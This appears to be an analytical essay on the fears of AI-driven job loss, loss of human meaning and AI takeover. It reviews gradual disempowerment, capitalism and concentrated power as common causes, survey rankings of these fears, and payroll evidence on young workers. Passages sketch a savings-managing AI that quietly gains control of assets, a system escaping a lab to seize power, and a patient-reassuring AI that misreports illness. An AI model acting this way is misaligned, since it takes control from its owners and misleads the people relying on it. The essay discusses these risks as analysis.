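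The other way requires no new property rights. Suppose a widow lets an AI system manage her savings, and it reinvests every gain in data centres. Her statements show that she gets richer each year, but she finds them too complicated to question and never takes any money out. She still owns all of it, but the system decides how her money is used. If millions of people do the same, AI systems control a large share of the world's assets without owning them.

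The widow's system is misaligned, so Davidson seems largely right that everyone loses power only if AI systems are at least slightly misaligned or people deliberately give power away. But such slight misalignment is easy to overlook. The system never lies to the widow, resists shutdown or breaks into a computer, so a developer who tested only for those behaviours would find nothing wrong.

### How much the theory covers

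Replacement explains part of the danger of a sudden takeover. A misaligned system can do far more damage once AI runs the banks, factories and armies. People also lose a form of protection when nobody needs them. One author observes that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large part of their population, which he attributes to their need for people's work. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to keep them alive.

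But replacement doesn't explain why a system would be misaligned, and a takeover could happen before machines had replaced most people. A system under test could escape from a laboratory and seize power while nearly everyone still had a job. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, treats faster and more dramatic catastrophes as separate threats. It describes gradual disempowerment as a concern partly because it could still happen in a world that had survived the others. Even if both dangers come from machines that outperform people, "capable AI" is too broad a common cause to be useful.

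The theory explains some losses of meaning better than others. It explains why artists would lose income and why people would stop feeling needed, since employers, states and even friends could do without them. It is less helpful for explaining the loss to a listener who wants to know that a person meant a song, because she may go on wanting that however good the machine's songs are. People can also lose their purpose while still directing every machine, as in Bostrom's solved world, where they could have nothing useful left to do.

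*The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a lecture at Harvard by an OpenAI employee speaking for himself, describes a future in which people lose both work and control. Machines run companies and governments better than people can, and people live comfortably but no longer decide where society is going. Those who still work do so as a kind of ritual. The lecturer accepts that competition pushes towards this future but refuses to regard it as inevitable. In his view, a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and she shouldn't lose it because a machine is more intelligent.

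Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to well-aligned AI, and he compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He and the lecturer would disagree about this even if they made the same forecast, because Davidson cares mainly about whether the decisions are good for people, while the lecturer also cares about who makes them.

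## The case that the common cause is who owns and directs the machines

Davidson and the OpenAI lecturer disagree about whether machines should make society's decisions. Other critics think people still make the decisions that matter, because somebody chooses what each machine is for. Most of humanity has no say in that choice, so these critics trace the three fears to people and institutions. Some blame capitalism, while others blame a habit of valuing people by their usefulness, or any arrangement that gives a few people control of powerful machines.

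### An oil well that has to pump

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could end the world, he may be advertising, because the warning implies that his product is powerful. But the same stories also frighten dockworkers, who have no AI to sell. In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) explain this shared fear by class. They describe capitalism as a system in which some people own assets that earn them more assets, while everyone else works for those owners. People in the two classes can find the same story about AI frightening for different reasons.

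Blix and Glimmer's main example is an oil well. The well is a technology that can extract oil, but because it is also capital, it has to. A chief executive who leaves the oil in the ground makes less profit than the shareholders expect, so they replace her with someone who will pump it. A company that makes less profit than its rivals shrinks or goes bankrupt. The well keeps pumping as if it had a will of its own, and no single person can stop it by changing their mind. Blix and Glimmer call this a "will without a willer". They draw on the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who thought people could hardly imagine a system with nobody in charge.

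Chatbots add a second illusion, that there is a speaker behind their words. If someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, you work out that he wants salt. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that people make the same kind of guess about a chatbot's intentions, even when no person wrote its words. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people combine the two illusions and attribute to this imagined speaker the drive for profit, the only will they have ever encountered in a machine.

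*Why We Fear AI* applies this reading to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, built to make paperclips, turns the whole Earth into paperclips. The book argues that capital already demands production without limit, and that the story wrongly blames the machine's intelligence for it. The fear of an uprising also depends on class. According to a summary by the bookseller Firestorm, workers may see in it their own tools turned against them, but the fear can equally be one of revolt and revolution, and Čapek's robots fit both descriptions.

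On this account, AI can also harm workers without eliminating their jobs. Working Library's *Why We Fear AI* quotes Blix and Glimmer as saying that companies use AI on their own employees to automate supervision and to lower wages by letting more people do a given job, as well as to raise productivity. Suppose a translation agency has software produce the first drafts, hires people with less training to correct them, and times every correction. The translators may still have jobs, but with lower pay and less freedom, and this can happen even if the software translates worse than they do.

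On art, Blix and Glimmer mention the 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and actors. The writers won a contract that forbids studios to replace them with AI, and the actors won a right to consent and fair pay when studios simulate their faces or voices. The strikes changed who could decide how to use the technology, even though the technology itself stayed the same.

Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, sees merits in the book but complains that it relies too heavily on familiar ideas from the academic left to allow a broader discussion of AI. Those ideas are strongest on wages and supervision, which socialists wrote about long before computers. They are less obviously able to explain why a machine might disobey its owner.

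### Denmark and ExxonMobil

The writer Ted Chiang has made a similar argument about capitalism. Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* recounts that in 2021 the journalist Ezra Klein asked him whether people should fear a superintelligent AI that can copy itself. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism".

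Chiang supported this with a thought experiment, which the blog kottke.org reproduces in *Ted Chiang*. Suppose the whole world worked like Denmark, with health care and child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and a basic income. Chiang thinks people would then worry much less about any new technology and could judge it on its merits, though he doesn't claim that every technology would become harmless. Companies lay people off to cut costs, and he sees nothing in the technology itself that requires layoffs.

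Chiang made his argument about control later, in an interview with Julien Crockett, *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025). He doubts that the "alignment problem" is new. He asks why large corporations behave so much worse than most of their employees, and whether solving a mathematical problem could fix that. He also asks whether anyone would want the oil company ExxonMobil to have an AI system that does exactly what its owner tells it. The alternative is a system that does what is best for the world even when its owner objects, and he can't imagine any corporation buying one.

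The dilemma shows that an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be unsafe for everyone else. But it omits a third possibility, a system that obeys its owner within limits set by law. Hauliers, for example, buy lorries with speed limiters because governments require them. Chiang also assumes that engineers can build a system that does exactly what its owner says, which people who fear a takeover doubt.

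On art, Chiang blames more than capitalism. He told Crockett that engineers, and the wider culture, judge too many things by the result alone. An enthusiast for AI pictures once asked him whether, if AI made better art than people, society should reject it just to protect artists' livelihoods. Chiang rejected the premise. He thinks nobody can call a work of art better without considering how it came about, unlike a tightened bolt, where it doesn't matter which wrench was used.

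He does think the profit motive influences which tools companies build. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that machine learning could help researchers find patterns they would otherwise miss, much as an electron microscope shows them things too small to see. But electron microscopes have too few buyers to make anyone a billion dollars. A company that has spent billions on AI needs millions of customers, so it sells something that saves them effort.

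### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, Chiang argued that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves, and that they have created "a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepted that companies resemble the AI systems people fear, because both can pursue one goal while ignoring everything else people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

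Alexander denies that the resemblance makes the fear absurd. He argues that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, which doesn't make fusion plants impossible. He also thinks Chiang has the history wrong, because Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up. Alexander distrusts this kind of diagnosis in his own profession too. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children and suggest that she is the one who hates them. They are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

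Alexander is right that the origin of a fear doesn't determine whether it is justified. The same objection applies to *Why We Fear AI*. Even if Blix and Glimmer have correctly explained why the paperclip story frightens people, a machine might still do something like it. The objection is weaker against the Denmark thought experiment, which is partly a claim about what would cause the harm. In the closing passage of his 2017 essay, quoted in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang asks companies only to rethink how they practise capitalism, and nowhere in the essay does he call for an end to it.

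### Taking away the profit motive

If capitalism is a common cause, all three threats should lessen when nobody can profit from AI. Suppose a national health service owns an AI system and trains it to reassure patients, using their ratings. The system might learn to tell seriously ill people that they are fine. Public ownership doesn't prevent this, because the fault comes from the training, and it wouldn't have prevented the similar mistake of the agent that ignored the moved coin.

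Someone who blames capitalism can reply that a common cause only has to make each threat worse. A company may release a doubtful system because a rival is about to release one, while a public health service can test it for another year. Public ownership would then give a misaligned system less opportunity to do harm, even if it didn't change the system's goals. This is a good reply where public owners are more patient, but they often aren't. Soviet planners had no shareholders, yet they took so much water from two rivers to grow cotton that the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, mostly dried up.

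Military rivalry is harder to explain with this theory. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack if its leaders were dead. A state can want such a system without a profit motive. Abolishing capitalism everywhere might not end military rivalries, since the Soviet Union and communist China fought each other on their border in 1969.

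Private profit can still make an arms race worse. Blix and Glimmer point out that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a US government commission on AI that strongly recommended buying drones and surveillance systems, and that he has backed companies selling such products. Without these financial interests, governments might buy fewer weapons, but they would still be under pressure to automate before an enemy does.

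Secure incomes would not be enough to protect art either, and Chiang's own account explains why. He asked Erickson's audience to imagine a machine that produces a moving picture at every press of a button. He doesn't think anyone could respond to each one as they might to Picasso's *Guernica*, because knowing that another picture is one press away makes them all seem disposable. That would be just as true in a world like Denmark, and a basic income would not help the uncle with the birthday songs.

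Chiang's best reply would be that companies produce so many effortless pictures because they need a mass market. Toolmakers under less pressure might invent something more like the electric guitar, which created new kinds of music but still takes years to master. This is plausible, but many people just want a picture quickly, and volunteers could give them a free program that makes one, so effortless pictures would probably exist without capitalism, though in smaller numbers.

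### A way of valuing people

Chiang's complaint about bolts and wrenches would apply to a state hospital as much as to a private company. Catholic social teaching starts from this kind of complaint. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is a formal letter of teaching "on safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

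*Rerum Novarum* doesn't fit a theory that blames capitalism alone, because Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism. He condemned employers who use people as things to make money with, and he held that a wage must be enough for a thrifty worker to live on, even if the worker has agreed to less. By that standard, an employer who pays a bookkeeper $2 an hour because a machine costs the same is wronging her, even if that is the market rate and she agreed to it.

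Pope Francis called the underlying error the "technocratic paradigm". His encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015) uses the term for an outlook that treats the world as raw material to be mastered. *Laudate Deum* (2023) describes it as thinking that goodness and truth flow automatically from technological and economic power. A manager can think this way without being greedy. For example, the manager of a public nursing home might replace conversation with a chatbot because the chatbot fills more minutes per resident.

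Francis also wrote in *Laudato Si'* that people have a vocation to work, that technology should not increasingly replace them, and that giving money to the poor should be a temporary remedy. He would therefore find something missing in Chiang's Denmark even if nobody there was poor. He warned that technology gives those with the knowledge and money to use it dominance over the rest of humanity. In *Laudate Deum*, he objected that AI and other recent inventions start from the idea of a human being with no limits. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, adds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements.

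Removing this outlook would help most with the loss of meaning. A retired miner who never believed that his worth depended on being useful would still miss his work but have less reason to feel like a freeloader. It could also reduce job loss, because employers and customers might accept higher costs to keep people in work, though anyone who did would have to compete with others who refused.

The outlook seems to have less to do with takeover. A well-meaning monastery could train an AI system to care for the sick and still end up with a misaligned one. A defender of the papal view can answer that people who accepted human limits would never build a machine too powerful for them to understand. That answer applies to armies and public laboratories as well as companies, so it is better than blaming profit. But this remedy may amount to not building the most advanced AI at all, which would pass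 the common-cause test trivially. Even then, a single government that kept the old outlook could build it.

### When a few people no longer need the rest

A third theory is that the common cause is concentrated power, whether it is held by shareholders, generals or party officials. The Edge essay *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* describes a perfect labour-saving machine that costs little more to copy than its raw materials. Even an entirely benign AI could leave a few people unimaginably rich and the rest "free to starve", in a world "policed by drones", unless the owners were willing to use the machines for everyone's benefit.

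The drones matter because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Suppose a plot to seize a country requires 10,000 soldiers and officials, and each has one chance in a thousand of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot requires only 20 people, the chance is 98 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that each person decides independently. Real soldiers tend to watch one another, which is why some large coups succeed, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who might refuse.

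Concentrated power could make each of the three risks worse. Workers who have lost their jobs depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines. A ruler who puts the whole army under one AI system gives that system everything it would need to take over if it were misaligned. If a few companies control most recommendations of songs and stories, they can decide whether human work reaches an audience.

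But spreading AI more widely would not necessarily lessen all three risks. Suppose a hundred companies in different countries have equally good systems, and none can dominate the others. They would still compete to sell bookkeeping for $2 an hour, and might reach that price sooner than a monopoly would. The uncle's niece could still get her song from any of them.

Spreading AI among many companies could raise or lower the risk of takeover. If 100 companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of building a system that escapes their control, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single company. But the other 99 companies' systems might help to contain an escaped system, whereas a single company's system would have no rivals to contain it. Whether spreading AI makes people safer therefore depends on how well the other systems could defend them.

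Those who consider power concentration the deepest danger can reply that it determines whether people can recover from the other threats, even if it doesn't cause them. Citizens who still hold power can tax the owners of machines, reserve some work for humans, or shut down a system that misbehaves. This argument is convincing for job loss and art, but it works for takeover only if citizens act before the system can resist them.

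Remedies for misalignment can also conflict with remedies for power concentration. A government that fears misaligned AI might allow only one heavily guarded laboratory to build the most capable systems. If the laboratory succeeded in making those systems obedient, whoever commanded its guards would control AI that nobody else could match.

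## How people rank the three fears and where their arguments part

A government that must choose between conflicting remedies will probably want to know what its voters fear most. Pollsters have asked them, but the answer depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

### Ticking a list and answering freely

Job loss comes first in the largest survey, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64 per cent of them and came first in every state. Cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself, worried 56 per cent. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

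People give a very different order when they aren't shown a list. In June 2025, 57 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that AI's risks to society were high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 per cent of this group, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less creative. Another 17 per cent mentioned losing control of the technology, and only 9 per cent mentioned jobs, according to New Space Economy (2025).

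Several differences between the questions could explain this. People given a list can easily tick several dangers, including ones they wouldn't have thought of themselves, whereas people who have to write an answer may give only the first reason that occurs to them. Anthropic asked about personal concerns, while Pew asked about risks to society. And a person can fear losing control of AI without believing that it will destroy civilisation.

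Anthropic also counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on a five-point scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 people, 64 are somewhat worried about job loss, 27 are at the top of the scale for rogue AI, and all other answers are at the bottom. Job loss ranks higher by the number of people worried, 64 to 27. But if each answer is scored by how many points it is above the bottom of the scale, rogue AI ranks higher, with 108 points to 64.

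Some survey questions can't show how people rank the three fears. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent said fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a rise from 61 to 73 per cent among adults under 30. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* used these figures to present job loss as most people's biggest fear. But Pew's question mentioned no other danger, and it measured what people expect, so someone could have answered "fewer jobs" without fearing that outcome.

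The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, a survey of American adults that Elon University published in October 2026, found that 83 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Sixty-five per cent agreed that people would feel less purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their work. A person can agree with this without expecting work to become less meaningful. Fifty-two per cent agreed that AI's effect on the workforce will leave most workers with little control over their futures. "Control" here has the broad sense that Chin and colleagues use and does not refer to rogue machines.

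Even the economic fear ranks higher or lower depending on its wording. Each year Chapman University asks Americans how much they fear a long list of things, from corrupt officials to world war. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that in spring 2026, AI hurting the economy came seventh, while AI replacing humans at work only made the top 25. AI harming politics came third.

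Fear of losing control looks less marginal in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that many respondents called scenarios in which AI "takes control" a major source of anxiety. Job loss and misuse were also among the most common fears, but the article gives no percentages for the three, so it doesn't show which was most common. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic.

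### Why a ranking of fears is not a ranking of risks

Polls would rank the risks themselves only if people feared each danger in proportion to how likely and how bad it is. Anthropic's data shows some sign of this for job loss. People with postgraduate degrees are nearly ten points more worried about it than people who left education after high school or earlier, and AI can already do more of their kind of work. But the pattern is reversed for cognitive dependency, where only about a fifth of those who worry would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who don't.

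People also respond more to dangers they can picture in their own lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think stories about extinction fail to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. If they are right, a low ranking for takeover is weak evidence of how likely it is.

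Most polls also leave respondents to decide whether "worried" means that something is likely or that it would be terrible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked about the two separately. Their American respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which favours dangers that arrive early. The similar impact scores are odd, because human extinction would be worse than any harm from biased software. Someone who had already given misinformation a nine may have had too little room left on a ten-point scale to show how much worse extinction would be.

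### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If people can worry about only so much, warnings about takeover could make them neglect harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an example of this complaint, a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. The participants were American, except in the second experiment, where half were British. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not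 in writing quality.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. The best evidence that the headlines reduced this concern comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

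*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this that the complaint is simply untrue. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, but the complaint is also about money, laws and policymakers' time. If a parliamentary committee has ten meetings left before an election, each one it uses to discuss extinction is one it can't use to discuss biased hiring software, however worried its members are about both. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also don't show whether worry about jobs distracts people from the loss of meaning, as Jon Cheney claimed in his Deseret News piece.

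### Taking the arguments apart

Surveys record people's conclusions about AI but not the reasoning behind them. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, where interviews often last two or three hours. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

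The models sorted the premises behind each conclusion into five kinds. Suppose a guest argues that self-driving lorries will harm drivers. "Many people drive lorries for a living" is a fact. "Lorries will drive themselves by 2035" is a forecast. "Cheap self-driving lorries put drivers out of work" is a causal claim, "losing a trade at fifty is a serious harm" is a value judgement, and "a driver who has to retire early has lost his job" is a definition.

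Next, the models paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. On extinction, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. On jobs, for example, one guest can say that AI will create new kinds of work while another says that its profits will go to a few people, and both could be right.

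Where two conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the premises that caused the conflict. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any of the others. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree on seven points about it. Four of these depend on one root, which is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technology is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance.

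The table shows how often disagreements stemmed from each kind of premise. The figures in brackets are the values expected if guests disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

| Kind of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
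| Value judgement | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% of all disagreements, roots or not (26%) |

On extinction and jobs, the two sides disagree mostly about what causes what and what will happen, though particular pairs of people can differ from this pattern. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about the causal questions of whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks a change that is good on average can still call for urgent action for the people it harms.

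The debate about relationships concerns AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thinks human company is preferable in itself. He doesn't dispute Kuyda's loneliness measurements, but for him a lower score may not be a benefit if it comes from time with a machine.

Causal claims were the largest source of disagreement in this debate, but value judgements and definitions caused more of it than their share of the premises would predict. The debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, however, and when Koçak and colleagues repeatedly resampled them, the figure for value judgements ranged from about 5 points below expectation to 21 points above it. Neither that difference nor the smaller one for definitions is statistically significant, although Koçak and colleagues report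 both in their abstract without this caveat.

All of this comes from one podcast, whose guests are much more likely than the people in YouGov's panel to build or study AI. Language models also did most of the reading, and they often had to guess, because about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated. Guests left values unstated more often than anything else. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and they did not check the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict.

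A further problem is that the debate is about companionship, not art or purpose, so conclusions about it may not apply to the fear about meaning. Huberman's position resembles Ted Chiang's because both care about how a result came about as well as the result itself. This suggests that the dispute over art may also come from a difference in values, but Koçak and colleagues didn't test that.

### What evidence can settle

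Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to change as evidence accumulates and research to narrow causal disputes, but they think disputes about values and definitions need translation or negotiation. This is encouraging about jobs, because if new kinds of work stop replacing the old ones, the change should be visible in employment and wage data, and governments can respond as the data come in. Even if Altman and Dalio came to agree on all the figures, they might still disagree about what society owes to the people who lost out.

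Forecasts about takeover are harder to check in time, because a takeover that proved the pessimists right might leave nobody able to act on the lesson. Researchers can study how weaker systems behave, how fast abilities improve and whether one AI system can reliably catch another misbehaving. This evidence helps with two of the three roots of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement. It helps much less with the other, whether people could recover from an AI disaster, because even a long record of recoveries can't show that people would recover from the next disaster.

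More debate between experts may not help much either. Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others asked experts with opposing views on AI risk to spend months working through their differences. Those experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, yet their views hardly converged.

On meaning, experiments can show whether people enjoy a song less once they learn that a machine made it, but not whether a widower is mistaken to want a song about grief to be written by someone who has grieved. Experiments also can't settle how much weight people should give the distant future.

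## Whether AI is replacing workers so far

Economists can check many claims about jobs against employers' hiring and pay records, which so far contain no sign that AI is causing a general loss of jobs. But employers have been hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does best, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### The 19 per cent gap

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

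Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have about 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent, so the gap doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

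Experienced workers had no such gap. Employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent across all ages, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them more often than before. If two junior accountants leave a firm and it replaces only one, a graduate misses out on a job but no layoff is recorded.

One reason to suspect AI is that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms. It was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has grown since.

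But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and adjusting for some of these differences shrinks the estimate. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
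| How much of the work people can do from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, which could be chance |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but this is hard to interpret. The adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, but it removes an effect unrelated to AI if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

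The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data, but only about 2 points behind in a large government survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. The decline is therefore probably real in those industries, but the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole American economy.

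### Remote work as a rival explanation

People can also do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home. A trainee analyst learns partly from a colleague at the next desk who notices her mistakes. If both work from home, she may learn more slowly and take up more of the colleague's time, so the firm has a reason to hire someone experienced instead.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in their exposure to AI or to remote work. Separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable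 from zero. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this calculation as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used CVs and classed people as junior by position and work history, while the payroll study went by age.

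The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Even in September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. But remote work, which spread in 2020, can explain why the gap was still widening in 2026 only if firms take years to change whom they hire. AI may therefore have done little to start the decline but more to prolong it, though no study has measured how much.

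Other economists blame the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. Adjusting the payroll data for interest rates barely changes the results, although the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and may not suit office work well.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) objects that unemployment has risen for both graduates and other young people, even though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests a broader problem in the job market, but AI could still be making it worse in some occupations. The unemployment rate for recent graduates was only a little over 5 per cent in July, according to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026).

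### Firms that use chatbots and firms that don't

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) measured whether workers actually used AI, which an occupation's exposure doesn't show. In late 2024, the study surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

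Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used a chatbot every day. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career jobs more than others, which is evidence against AI having caused the decline.

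The work had changed more than the pay. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbots' output.

The Danish comparison can miss harm that spreads from one firm to another. Suppose two law firms compete for the same clients and only one buys a chatbot. That firm lowers its fees, the other has to match them, and both hire fewer trainees. A researcher comparing the two would find no effect. The data also stop in December 2024, when most of the workers studied were using chatbots to help with tasks rather than handing whole jobs to agents.

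Evidence on pay from other countries is mixed. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Azar and colleagues, who found that starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3 per cent at firms exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and starting pay for young Americans, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent effect of AI.

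### Layoffs and payrolls in late 2026

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October and the most for any November since 2022, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Companies attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 per cent, to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of the consultancy's figures.

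Announced job cuts attributed to AI reached 142,393 in the year to November, 160 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent over the same period, so AI's share of them rose from about 5 to 21 per cent. But the AI cuts amount to fewer than one in every thousand American jobs.

The companies citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology companies, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This could be an early sign that automation is spreading.

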